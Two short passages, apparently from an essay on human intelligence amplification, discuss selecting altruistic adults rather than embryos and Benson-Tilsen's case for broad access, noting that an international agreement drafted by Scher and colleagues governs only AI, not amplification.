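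The institution can select altruistic adults because others have observed their conduct for years. If it started with embryos, it would have to wait for the children to grow up and then choose among them, and some might refuse the job their parents or governments had intended for them. It would need more births than it wanted researchers, and the people it turned away would be just as able as those it accepted.

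Benson-Tilsen's answer is to make amplification widely available, so that the majority also becomes better at restraining anyone who abuses it. This would spread power more evenly than amplifying only a small team. It would also take longer and cost more, and the first group to reach the threshold might finish its work before most people had access. A government that wanted the advantage for itself would have a strong reason to keep that group small. The agreement would therefore have to control who amplifies people and for what purpose, as well as who trains AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers only AI.
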